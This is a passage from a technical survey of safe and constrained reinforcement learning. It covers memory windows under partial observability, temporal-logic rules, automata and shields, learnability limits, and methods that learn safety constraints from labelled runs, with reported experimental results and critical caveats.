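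Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, study this remedy under a limit on expected discounted cost. The window holds the last l actions and l + 1 observations. Their main assumption is that old information fades. Two agents with different beliefs about where they are must come closer to agreement, by at least a fraction κ, after each shared action and observation. The error in both expected reward and expected cost is then at most

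2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

so it shrinks geometrically as the window grows. A policy that seems to meet the limit in the simplified model can exceed the true limit by this error, and the designer can compensate by lowering the limit in the model by the same amount.

They tested windows of length 0 to 4 on a grid of 49 cells. The agent had to reach a goal while limiting its visits to unsafe cells, but it received only one of five noisy observations, such as "edge" or "near hazard". The limit on expected discounted cost was 0.692. The table gives averages over all policies from 10,000 rounds of training.

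| Window length l | Full windows | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

Longer memory improved both reward and safety. With four past actions, the reward came close to 3.426, which was the reward of a reference policy that used the complete history and met the cost limit. But the average cost was still 34% over the limit, and each extra step of memory multiplied the number of windows by 20. Zaccaria and colleagues had not lowered the limit in the model to allow for the error, because they didn't know κ for this task. When they tried lower limits with a window of length 3, both the cost and the reward fell.

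The error formula is of little use for windows this short. If κ were ½, it would allow an error of 12.5 at length 4, but no policy can have a discounted total above 10 with the experiment's discount factor of 0.9.

Fading also helps only with information about where the agent is now. A cost from the first step counts just as much against an undiscounted budget after 1,000 steps, so a short window can't replace the running total. But a ten-step moving average can be computed exactly from the current cost and a window of the last nine costs.

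## Constraints on order and timing

The rule "after the dirty zone, do not enter the kitchen until cleaned" depends on the order of events. A short window of recent steps can't enforce it, because a robot that got dirty a thousand steps ago is still dirty. A running total that adds a fixed amount for each visit can't either, because the total is the same whether the robot visits the cleaning station before or after the dirty zone. Wachi and colleagues do not include such rules in their seven numerical formulations, but they mention formal languages, such as linear temporal logic, as a way to write them.

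### Linear temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a notation for statements about the order of events. A formula starts from *propositions*, facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". It combines them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with four temporal operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X a | a is true at the next step |
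| G a | a is true now and at every later step |
| F a | a is true now or at some later step |
| a U b | b becomes true at some point, and a is true until then |

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write three standard control tasks as LTL formulas. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, and driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal. Swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is F G up, meaning that from some moment on the pendulum is always up.

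The operator X can express timing. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a valve that must stay closed for at least three seconds whenever it closes. With one step per second, the formula is

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

The obvious formula for the kitchen rule is

G(dirty → (¬kitchen U clean))

where "dirty" is true in the dirty zone and "clean" at the cleaning station. But U also requires the cleaning to happen, so a robot that gets dirty and then stays in the corridor forever breaks this rule. A designer who only wants to keep dirt out of the kitchen needs a weaker formula:

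G(dirty → ((¬kitchen U clean) ∨ G ¬kitchen))

### Safety and liveness

The weaker formula is a *safety property*, which Alshiekh and colleagues define as a rule that every violating run breaks after finitely many steps, in a way that no later steps can repair. A run breaks the kitchen rule when the dirty robot enters the kitchen. State constraints are the simplest safety properties. A budget that accumulated cost may never exceed is also a safety property.

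A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually, for example that a dirty robot visits the cleaning station. No finite run breaks this rule, because the robot could still go there later. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses the fact that every temporal-logic rule combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, the stronger kitchen formula is the weaker one plus G(dirty → F clean).

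A program with an accurate model of the environment can enforce a safety property by blocking any action that might violate it or lead to a state from which a violation is unavoidable. With a liveness property, there may be no such action to block. Suppose a dirty robot must eventually reach a cleaning station. Waiting one more step doesn't break this rule, however long the robot has already waited, but waiting forever does. If the program blocks waiting at some step, it is stricter than the rule, and if it never does, the robot can wait forever. Without being stricter than the rule, the program can only keep the robot out of places from which it could no longer reach the station.

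A runtime program can still enforce liveness if it does more than veto individual actions. *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents a method for all ω-regular rules, which include every LTL formula. The method uses *strategy templates* to represent strategies in a game against the environment, and it can adjust how it interferes with a trained policy while the agent is running.

A simpler solution is to add a deadline. "Visit the cleaning station within 20 steps of getting dirty" is a safety property, because the violation occurs at a definite step. The program then has to record that the robot is dirty and count the steps since it got dirty.

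### The automaton for the kitchen rule

The weaker kitchen rule needs an automaton with three states. It starts in Clean and changes state according to the cell the robot enters:

| Current state | Dirty zone | Cleaning station | Kitchen | Any other cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Dirty | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Dirty | Dirty | Clean | Violated | Dirty |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

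The *product* of the automaton and the environment has one state for each pair of a cell and an automaton state. Suppose the robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four kitchen cells, three dirty cells and one cleaning station. With three automaton states, that gives 25 × 3 = 75 pairs, but many can't occur. The robot can't be Clean in a dirty cell, which leaves 22 Clean pairs, and it can't be Dirty in the kitchen or at the cleaning station, which leaves 20 Dirty pairs. All the Violated pairs can merge into one because nothing the robot does later can undo a violation. The product therefore has 22 + 20 + 1 = 43 states.

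In the product, the kitchen rule is a state constraint that the robot must never enter the Violated state. As with a remaining budget, the policy must take the automaton's state as input, because the right action in the corridor depends on whether the robot is dirty.

An automaton for the stronger formula can use the same three states with a different acceptance test. A *Büchi automaton* accepts an endless run if it visits at least one accepting state infinitely often. If Clean is the only accepting state, the automaton rejects both a robot that stays dirty forever and one that takes dirt into the kitchen.

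### Costs and rewards on transitions

Once the state includes the automaton, a designer can assign a cost to each transition into a violation and use an ordinary constrained method. For the kitchen rule, a cost of 1 on entering Violated works like the flag for past violations. Limiting the mean of this cost gives a chance constraint, so some runs may still break the rule.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds such costs to the standard algorithm PPO. Each rule has its own automaton, cost limit and Lagrange multiplier.

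They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with rules about collisions, leaving the road and crossing lane markings. The version with the stricter cost limit had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for plain PPO and 0.233 for an ordinary Lagrangian version. Each figure comes from only three training runs, whose results varied by about 0.1, so the differences may be due to chance. It is also unclear how much the temporal rules helped. The collision rate was 0.159 without the collision rule. A version with a loose limit on collisions and no temporal rules had a rate of 0.193 and completed 27% of its routes, compared with 8% for the strict version with all the rules.

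A second task had rules such as "avoid blue until green". The ordinary Lagrangian agent earned the most reward there but had a violation cost of 57, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its lack of memory for temporal rules. The automata added only about 4% to training time in this task and less than 1% in CARLA.

*Reward machines* attach rewards, rather than costs, to the automaton's transitions. For the kitchen robot, the machine could give a reward of 1 for each delivery made in the Clean state and end the run on a violation. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, trace the idea to a 2018 paper on tasks with a finite horizon. Because the designer knows the machine, the agent can learn about several machine states from one step. After crossing the corridor while clean, for example, it can also work out what reward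 the same move would have received while dirty.

But a reward machine with finite rewards has the same weakness as a fixed penalty. The robot loses its future deliveries when the run ends, and a large enough immediate reward can outweigh that loss.

### Shields

A *shield* is a safety filter that a program computes from a temporal-logic rule. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate it with a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn how to save energy, but the shield enforces the rules from the start. The program constructs the shield in five steps:

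1. It translates the rules into an automaton.
2. It takes a second automaton, called an *abstraction*, that describes the environment. The abstraction must allow everything that the real environment can do, but it can leave out anything irrelevant to the rules. For the tank, it covers the water level and ignores energy use.
3. It combines the two automata into a game in which the environment chooses how the water level changes and the agent chooses the valve setting. The tank's game has 602 states.
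4. It finds the *winning region*, the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.
5. It allows an action only if every possible next state is in the winning region.

The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the agent opened it at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could fill the tank. The formula doesn't include the 93-litre limit, so the program calculates it by planning ahead.

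The winning region plays the same role as the largest feasible set for a braking car. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state in the same way, as one from which the controller has some strategy that keeps the run safe regardless of what the environment does.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield before or after the agent's choice. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent propose an action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The environment and the shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges without a shield also converges with one if the agent can observe the shield's state. Like other safety filters, a post-posed shield has to stay in place after training.

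In one experiment, a robot on a 9 × 9 grid had to visit coloured regions in order, without crashing or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The program computed the shield for this task in two seconds, and shields for three other tasks took two seconds or less. The shielded agents broke no rules and did at least as well as the unshielded ones. They often learned faster, partly because they could learn about both the action they had proposed and the one the shield replaced it with.

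These shields block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On slippery ground, this might leave the robot with no permitted actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore lets the designer choose a probability threshold. A threshold above zero permits some risk, so the shield no longer guarantees that every run is safe. In one of the paper's tests, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. The software automatically generates a model of the grid and computes the shield once, before training.

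The main difficulty with shielding is that it relies on an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that such a model is unavoidable when safety depends on the state of the environment. In Zhang and colleagues' task with coloured zones, a shielded agent had a wall-hitting rate of 12%, compared with 3.7% for plain PPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the robot's continuous movement. If the shield was meant to prevent these collisions, its model must have been wrong or too coarse.

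### Signal temporal logic

An automaton detects a violation only when it happens, so the agent gets no warning that it is close to one. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) extends LTL to quantities such as distance and speed, and can attach time limits to operators, as in "reach the station within 20 seconds". Each run receives a *robustness score* ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and the size of ρ shows by how much.

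The score starts with a margin for each proposition. For "at least 1 metre from the kitchen", the margin is the distance minus 1. The standard rules for combining margins are:

- "Always" takes the lowest score over time.
- "Eventually" takes the highest score over time.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

Suppose a dirty robot must always stay at least 1 metre from the kitchen, and its distances at three successive steps are 4, 2.5 and 1.3 metres. Its margins are 3, 1.5 and 0.3, so its score for this requirement is the smallest, 0.3. The robot must also get within 1 metre of the cleaning station at some point, and its distances from the station are 6, 3 and 0.4 metres. Those margins are −5, −2 and 0.6, so its score is the largest, 0.6. The score for both requirements together is the smaller of the two scores, 0.3.

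A learning algorithm can use the score to distinguish a narrow failure from a large one. But the score depends on a single worst or best moment, so improving the rest of the run doesn't change it. If a formula combines metres with degrees, the designer also has to choose a scale for each, which is partly the same problem as choosing penalty weights.

Manganaris and colleagues combine robustness scores with an automaton. For each automaton state, their program finds the events that would make success impossible and sets a safety condition that rules them out. In the kitchen example, the condition in the Dirty state is "not in the kitchen", and the Clean state has none. The remaining transitions show how to make progress, and the program uses them as goals.

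For each action, the agent then learns the expected future reward and the expected value of the lowest safety score still to come. It chooses the most rewarding action whose safety value is above zero. This is the reachability method for state constraints, with the sign reversed and applied to the product of environment and automaton.

They tested the method on a simulated moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with five tasks each and five training runs per task. In one task, the agent had to avoid a zone until it reached a first goal, and could then enter the zone on its way to a second. The method succeeded in 97.5% of test runs with the quadcopter, 87.5% with the four-legged robot and 60% with the moving point. A reward-machine method succeeded in at most 2.5% of test runs with any of the three, and a method that trained a separate policy for each goal never succeeded.

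When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest safety score with an ordinary sum of costs, success on tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They argue that predicting whether a run will ever become unsafe is easier than predicting a long sum of future costs. They also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three points in order inside a cabinet. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs and then worked on the real arm.

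The safety value is an average, like SCPO's limit on the expected highest cost, so some runs can still be unsafe. The method also can't handle LTL formulas that no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise, such as F G up, the formula for the pendulum.

### Large automata and rare rewards

A short formula can need a large automaton. To check that a robot visits ten rooms in a fixed order, an automaton needs 11 states, one for each number of rooms visited so far. If the robot may visit them in any order, the automaton needs a state for each possible set of visited rooms, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. On the 5 × 5 grid, the product would then have up to 25,600 states. In the worst case, the size of a deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

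Zhang and colleagues run a separate automaton for each rule, which avoids building one large automaton. But the number of combinations of automaton states still multiplies with each added rule, and the policy has to learn how to behave in every combination that matters.

The agent may also receive very little feedback. If only completing the whole formula earns a reward, an untrained agent may never receive one. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier LTL methods because their reward functions are often too inflexible to encourage exploration.

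Manganaris and colleagues measured the effect of *hindsight experience replay* by removing it from their method. This technique relabels a run that missed its goal as if the place it reached had been the goal, so the agent also learns from failures. Without it, the average success rate on four of the five tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

### Which formulas can an agent learn?

Yang and colleagues prove a more basic limit. The standard guarantee in learning theory is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. Here it means that, for any ε and δ, the algorithm must have probability at least 1 − δ of finding a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

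They prove that an LTL formula has this guarantee in every environment only if it is *finitary*, meaning that the first N steps of a run, for some fixed N, always determine whether the run satisfies it. "a is true for two steps" is finitary, but "a is always true" and "a is eventually true" are not. The kitchen rule isn't finitary either, unless the designer limits it to a fixed number of steps.

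The proof uses two environments that look almost identical. The agent starts in a state with two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. Repeating the correct action eventually reaches the goal with probability one, while repeating the wrong action never reaches it.

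Until the agent has seen a move to the goal or the trap, it can only guess which environment it is in. The chance of seeing no such move in N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, and in at least one of the two environments the guess is wrong at least half the time. To keep the probability of failure below δ, the agent therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this is 16 attempts if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of attempts is enough for every environment. The same argument applies to the safety rule "never enter the trap".

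Discounted reward avoids this problem because events in the distant future hardly count, so a transition that is unlikely to happen soon has little effect on the total. In LTL, an event after a million steps counts as much as one at the first step.

Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms for LTL on this kind of environment. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy with 90% probability rose steeply.

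The theorem is about learning from experience in an unknown environment, so it doesn't affect a shield's guarantee, which comes from an abstraction the designer already has.

### Learning with weaker guarantees or more knowledge

One way around the theorem is to replace the formula with a discounted version, which Yang and colleagues conjecture is PAC-learnable. But the discounted version can rank the wrong policy highest. Suppose one route always reaches the goal in 100 steps, and another reaches it in 5 steps but only half the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reliable route has a value of 0.37 and the unreliable one 0.48. With a factor of 0.999, the values are 0.90 and 0.50, so the reliable route ranks higher. A large enough factor gives the right policy, but Majumdar and colleagues point out that the designer doesn't know in advance how large it has to be.

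Another option is to assume a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. If the limit is 0.01, a possible transition has at least a 99% chance of appearing within 459 attempts, so an agent that hasn't seen it by then can be fairly sure that it is impossible. Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use this assumption to learn which transitions exist. They can then reduce any LTL formula to reaching one set of states while avoiding another.

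In each episode, their algorithm estimates a range of plausible transition probabilities. Until a deadline, it follows the policy that would do best under the most favourable probabilities in that range. Its *regret* is the gap between the best possible probability of satisfying the formula and the current policy's probability, summed over all episodes. They prove that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average gap per episode shrinks towards zero.

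*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't require the designer to know the lower limit. It guesses ½ in the first stage, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on. Eventually the guess falls below the true limit, and from then on each stage has a PAC guarantee. The permitted error also halves at each stage. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so the permitted error eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best. After that, stage k fails to find an optimal policy with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail.

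This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent never knows whether it has reached that stage. The paper's general bound is also extremely conservative. For an environment with 10 states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, it allows the gap between policies to be as small as about 10⁻⁵⁸, which would require 193 stages.

In practice, the algorithm was much faster. On nine standard benchmarks, the quality of its policies settled at a median of stage 2. But on the one benchmark that Palasamudram and colleagues describe in detail, the algorithm's upper and lower estimates began to converge only around stage 16, so the agent had found an optimal policy long before there was evidence that it was optimal.

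*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) calculates how many samples are needed when the formula also has a constraint. The agent maximises the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, subject to visiting another set infinitely often with at least a given probability. For example, a robot might have to keep servicing several sites and keep returning to its charger.

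Even this simple problem can require memory. Suppose a robot at a junction can go left to a site or right to a charger, and returns to the junction after each visit. A deterministic policy without memory always goes the same way, so it never visits the other place. Choosing one such policy at random at the start of each run doesn't help, because each run still visits only one place. One bit recording the last place visited lets the robot alternate between them.

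Their algorithm can sample any action in any state from a simulator. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs

1/p + B/ε²

samples for each pair of state and action. Here p is a lower limit on certain transition probabilities, B bounds how long the agent takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, and ε is the permitted error. With B = 100 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 10,000. If p is 0.01, the first term adds only 100, but if p is one in a million, it adds a million. Wagner and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the cost of rare transitions.

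## Learning a constraint from labelled trajectories

Automata and shields both need a written rule, but for some tasks nobody can write one. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that briefly leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. A simple cost, such as time spent outside the lane, penalizes this like any other swerve. Whether the swerve is acceptable depends on the speed, the weather and how clear the road is, and a cost function would have to cover every such case. A person watching a recording can still judge whether the drive was acceptable.

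Several methods learn a constraint from judgements like this. The simplest judgement is a single label for a whole run, safe or unsafe.

### Which step made the run unsafe?

Policy optimisation works best with a cost for every step, but a label on a 1,000-step trajectory doesn't show which steps caused the violation (the *credit-assignment problem*).

Sometimes a combination of steps makes a run unsafe. Suppose a person watches the robot with a budget of 1 and labels its four possible runs. Only the run that crosses the wet patch and then takes the shortcut is unsafe, although each of those steps also occurs in a safe run. A model that gives each step a fixed probability of being safe and multiplies them can't fit these labels, because the safe runs require high probabilities for both steps and the unsafe run requires their product to be low. To fit them, the model has to score the shortcut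 differently depending on what came before it.

### SafeSAC-H

Low and Kumar's method SafeSAC-H, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a run one step at a time and keeps a summary h of what it has read. At each step it takes the state, the action and the current summary, and produces two things: a new summary, and the logarithm of the probability pₜ that this step is safe given the past. The log-probability that the whole run is safe is the sum

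log p₀ + log p₁ + … + log p_T

Training adjusts the network until this sum matches the labels. For a safe run, the sum must be close to zero, so every pₜ must be close to 1. For an unsafe run, one very low pₜ is enough to move the sum away from zero. The network therefore learns scores for individual steps even though the labels apply to whole runs or segments.

The policy receives h together with the ordinary state, so h acts as a learned augmented state. In the robot example, the network could learn a summary that differs between the two patches, so the policy could take the shortcut only after the dry patch.

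The designer chooses a target d, the share of runs that should be safe. If X is the sum of log-probabilities for a run, the network's estimate that the run is safe is eˣ, and the constraint is

E[eˣ] ≥ d

This is a chance constraint, with the network's estimate in place of the true verdict. It is awkward to optimise because the exponential of a sum doesn't split into separate charges for each step. Low and Kumar replace it using *Jensen's inequality*. The exponential function curves upwards, so the average of eˣ is never less than e raised to the average of X:

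E[eˣ] ≥ e^(E[X])

If E[X] ≥ log d, the right side is at least d, and so is the left. It is therefore enough to require E[X] ≥ log d, or equivalently

E[Σ −log pₜ] ≤ −log d

This is an ordinary expected-cost constraint in which the cost of each step is −log pₜ. With d = 0.9, the budget is about 0.105 for the whole run. SafeSAC-H enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier.

The new constraint can be much stricter than the old one. Suppose the network gives every safe run a probability of 0.999 and every unsafe run a probability of 0.001. The original constraint then allows about 10% of runs to be unsafe. Under the replacement, each unsafe run counts as 6.9 toward the limit, so only about 1.5% can be unsafe. A run counts for more when the network is more confident that it is unsafe.

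Low and Kumar tested SafeSAC-H on nine simulated tasks with rules that depend on the past. A two-legged walker had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. In other tasks, a ball or a car could be outside a safe zone for at most 15% of the last 20 steps. A designer who knew these rules could add a window of recent steps to the state, but here the network had to learn from the labels alone which past information to keep.

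For each task, the researchers collected about 400,000 runs from an agent that was learning without constraints, and a script labelled these runs and segments of them. The trained networks were 97–99% accurate. The target was for 90% of runs to be safe, measured with the true rule instead of the network's estimate. On the seven robot tasks, SafeSAC-H converged to policies that met this target on average over ten training runs.

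They also removed one part of the method at a time:

- **Without the summary.** When the policy and its critics did not receive h, the method did worse on the walker, a one-legged hopper and a car driving in circles. It still did fairly well on most other tasks. The current state often gives some indication of the recent past, since a robot that is moving fast now was probably moving fast a moment ago.
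- **Without the bound.** When the multiplier followed the original constraint instead of the Jensen version, the method missed the 90% target on all seven robot tasks. Low and Kumar conclude that it set the multiplier too low. The original constraint also leaves no margin for the network's mistakes, because it is satisfied as soon as the *predicted* share of safe runs reaches 90%.

The script could produce so many labels only because it already contained the rule. At one minute per run, a person would need about 6,700 hours to label 400,000 runs. The experiments therefore show that labels can be enough to learn such rules, but not that people could supply enough of them.

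### TraCeS

TraCeS, which shares two authors with SafeSAC-H, needs far fewer labelled runs. It asks a slightly different question at each step: has this run broken the rule *yet*? Let qₜ be the estimated probability that it hasn't by step t. The blame for a step is the ratio of two neighbouring estimates,

rₜ = qₜ / qₜ₋₁, with r₀ = q₀

If we multiply the ratios together, everything cancels except the last estimate:

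r₀ · r₁ · … · r_T = q_T

Suppose the estimates at four successive steps are 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.29. The ratios are 0.98, 0.99, 0.31 and 0.97, so the third step gets nearly all the blame. The fourth step gets almost none, even though the run has probably broken the rule by then. As in SafeSAC-H, the cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its ratio, here 0.02, 0.01, 1.17 and 0.03.

This assigns blame to the step that crosses the limit, not to the earlier steps that used up the budget. For the robot, only taking the shortcut after the wet patch would be blamed. This gives the policy the information it needs, provided that it also receives the summary of the past. In tests with a hidden budget of 25, Low and colleagues found that the learned cost was concentrated around the step where the true total crossed 25.

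The designer doesn't need to know the cost function or the budget, only the share of runs that should be acceptable. Low and colleagues set this share to 0.9. Values of 0.8 and 0.99 gave similar results, while 0.5 led to higher costs.

The method alternates between training the policy and improving the estimator. The estimator also measures its own uncertainty, and the runs with the highest uncertainty get labels. Once at least 20 newly selected runs have labels, the estimator trains on both these and older labelled runs. This keeps it up to date as the policy behaves in new ways.

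Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with an *oracle* on 12 simulated tasks. The oracle is a Lagrangian version of PPO that receives the true costs and the budget of 25. The table shows results for five of the tasks, averaged over eight training runs.

| Task | Oracle: reward | Oracle: cost | TraCeS: reward | TraCeS: cost | Labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 17.4 | 11.3 | 4,005 |
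| HalfCheetah | 3,008 | 2.1 | 2,373 | 22.4 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 | 29.1 | 1,611 | 17.1 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 | 10.3 | 2,211 | 24.1 | 5,735 |
| BallRun | 580 | 17.8 | 457 | 24.7 | 2,627 |

TraCeS kept the mean cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, while the oracle exceeded 25 on five. TraCeS got a higher reward than the oracle on Hopper and 79–99% of the oracle's reward on the other tasks. With only 1,000 labelled runs per task during policy training, it still kept the mean cost below 25 on every task, though its reward was usually lower. A simpler model that learned a cost function and a budget separately exceeded 25 on seven tasks, despite having 6,000 or 12,000 labelled runs. One difficulty for that model is that the labels don't determine the budget, since adding the same amount to the budget and to every run's total cost leaves all the labels unchanged.

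These results don't show whether TraCeS met its target, which is a share of acceptable runs, because the table reports only mean costs. On BallRun, a mean of 24.7 is possible even if 80% of runs have a cost of 26 and the rest have a cost of 19.5. The labels also gave more detail than one verdict per run, because a script checked each selected run every 5 or 20 steps. A 1,000-step run checked every 20 steps counted as one labelled run but had 50 labels, which located the violation to within 20 steps. The estimator was also pretrained on existing labelled runs, although in a test on four tasks it kept the mean cost below 25 without pretraining.

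A small study used a human annotator instead of a script. The two-legged HalfCheetah had to stay upright for 150 steps, and the annotator labelled 100 trajectories for each of three training runs. The annotator then judged 30 test trajectories per method without knowing which method produced them. The HalfCheetah stayed upright in 67% of the trajectories from TraCeS, 50% of those from an earlier method called RLSF, and 33% of those from the simpler model. With so few test trajectories, the lead over RLSF could be due to chance, and 67% is well below the 90% used as a target elsewhere.

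### Violations that the agent can undo

TraCeS assumes that once a run has broken the rule, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. Its estimates can therefore only fall as a run continues. A budget on non-negative costs and a ban on entering a zone both fit this assumption.

A drive can break a limit on average speed partway through and still meet it by the end. The earlier driver covers half the road at 120 km/h and half at 80, with a limit of 100 on the average. At the halfway point the average is 120, so an annotator would mark the drive as a violation. By the end the average is 96, so the annotator would mark it as acceptable. TraCeS can't fit both labels, because its estimate would have to rise. SafeSAC-H has the same problem, since it assumes that every segment of a safe run is safe.

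If people label only complete drives, the model could still fit such a rule by attributing the whole violation to the last step. But it would have to be able to identify the last step, and the agent would get no earlier warning. In temporal logic terms, the assumption suits safety properties but not rules that let the agent fix a problem later, such as "a dirty robot must eventually be cleaned".

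### When the budget is known

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, a method for cases where the designer knows the budget but not which states are unsafe. An evaluator watches a run, divides it into segments and labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. In TraCeS, by contrast, a few steps that incur cost are acceptable as long as the total stays within the hidden budget.

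In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. For long segments this product shrinks towards zero, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every state in a segment the segment's label and train an ordinary classifier on single states. With unlimited data, the classifier's estimate that a state is safe is

(appearances in safe segments) ÷ (appearances in all segments)

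and the learned cost is 1 if this is below ½. A state that is truly unsafe never appears in a safe segment, so it always gets a cost of 1. A harmless state can get the wrong cost. If a corridor appears 60 times in unsafe segments, because it leads to a hazard, and 40 times in safe ones, its estimate is 0.4 and the classifier marks it as unsafe.

The learned cost can therefore be too high but never too low, so a policy that stays within the budget under the learned cost also stays within it under the true cost. The proof requires correct labels and data that cover every state and action. Overestimating the cost makes the policy too cautious. In one task with a car, RLSF earned 9.4, while the best agent that knew the true cost earned 14.3. Raising the budget to compensate helped, but the guarantee no longer holds if the designer raises it by more than the unknown error.

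Chirra and colleagues tested the method with labels from a script. On seven of 11 benchmark tasks, it came within about 80% of the best agent that knew the true cost. It also outperformed Hoang and colleagues' method of learning from good and bad runs, even though that method received feedback on every run. A cost learned while training a simple point robot worked for training a four-legged robot on the same task, with no new labels.

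Chirra and colleagues needed only one label per run on seven tasks, but had to label every step on the others. Some of those tasks had small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly. In the driving tasks, an untrained driver was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, and the classifier would have learned nothing from the labels.

Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with RLSF on eight of their tasks. TraCeS earned more reward on six of them, and RLSF often had a much lower cost. But they gave RLSF the same labels as TraCeS, which mark when the total cost passes the budget, while RLSF was designed for labels that mark any unsafe state. The comparison may therefore understate what RLSF can do.

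### Bad examples, written rules and expert demonstrations

Sometimes the only labelled recordings are of bad behaviour. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses a few runs that earned a high reward unsafely, for example by driving through red lights, and a large unlabelled set of high-reward runs, some safe and some not. The agent learns entirely from these recordings, which contain no rewards or costs.

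OSIL learns a cost for each state and action by comparing pairs of runs. If the predicted total costs of a bad run and a mixed run are C₁ and C₂, the model's probability that the bad run is worse is

e^(C₁) / (e^(C₁) + e^(C₂))

With totals of 3 and 1, this is 0.88. Training pushes it towards 1 for every pair. That target is sometimes wrong, because a mixed run can be as unsafe as the run it is paired with, but mixed runs have lower costs on average. The policy then imitates the mixed set while a penalty steers it away from high predicted costs. The penalty grows when the policy's choices have higher costs than those in the recordings. The final training rule has no cost budget for the designer to set.

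On six simulated tasks, OSIL was about as safe as a constrained decision transformer that had the true rewards and costs. When Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of bad runs from 50 to 5 in one task, OSIL's performance declined gradually but remained better than that of the competing methods. They say the main limitation is that OSIL needs many high-reward recordings.

People can also state a rule in words when they can't write it as a cost function. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a system called TTCT on rules such as "Don't touch lava after you touch grass." A language model converts the rule into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for the run so far. Training on runs paired with rules they break makes the two lists similar at the step where the violation occurs. During policy training, a similarity above a threshold counts as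 a violation and gets a cost of 1. Another part of the system assigns smaller costs to earlier steps that make a violation more likely, such as stepping on grass.

In tests with more than 200 rules across two simulated environments, agents trained on these predicted costs broke the rules up to four times less often than agents trained on the true cost. This was possible because the true cost stayed at zero until a rule was broken, so it gave no earlier warning. When Dong and colleagues removed the smaller costs that served as warnings, the agents did about as well as those trained on the true cost, so the advantage came mainly from the warnings. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the violation rate was still above zero.

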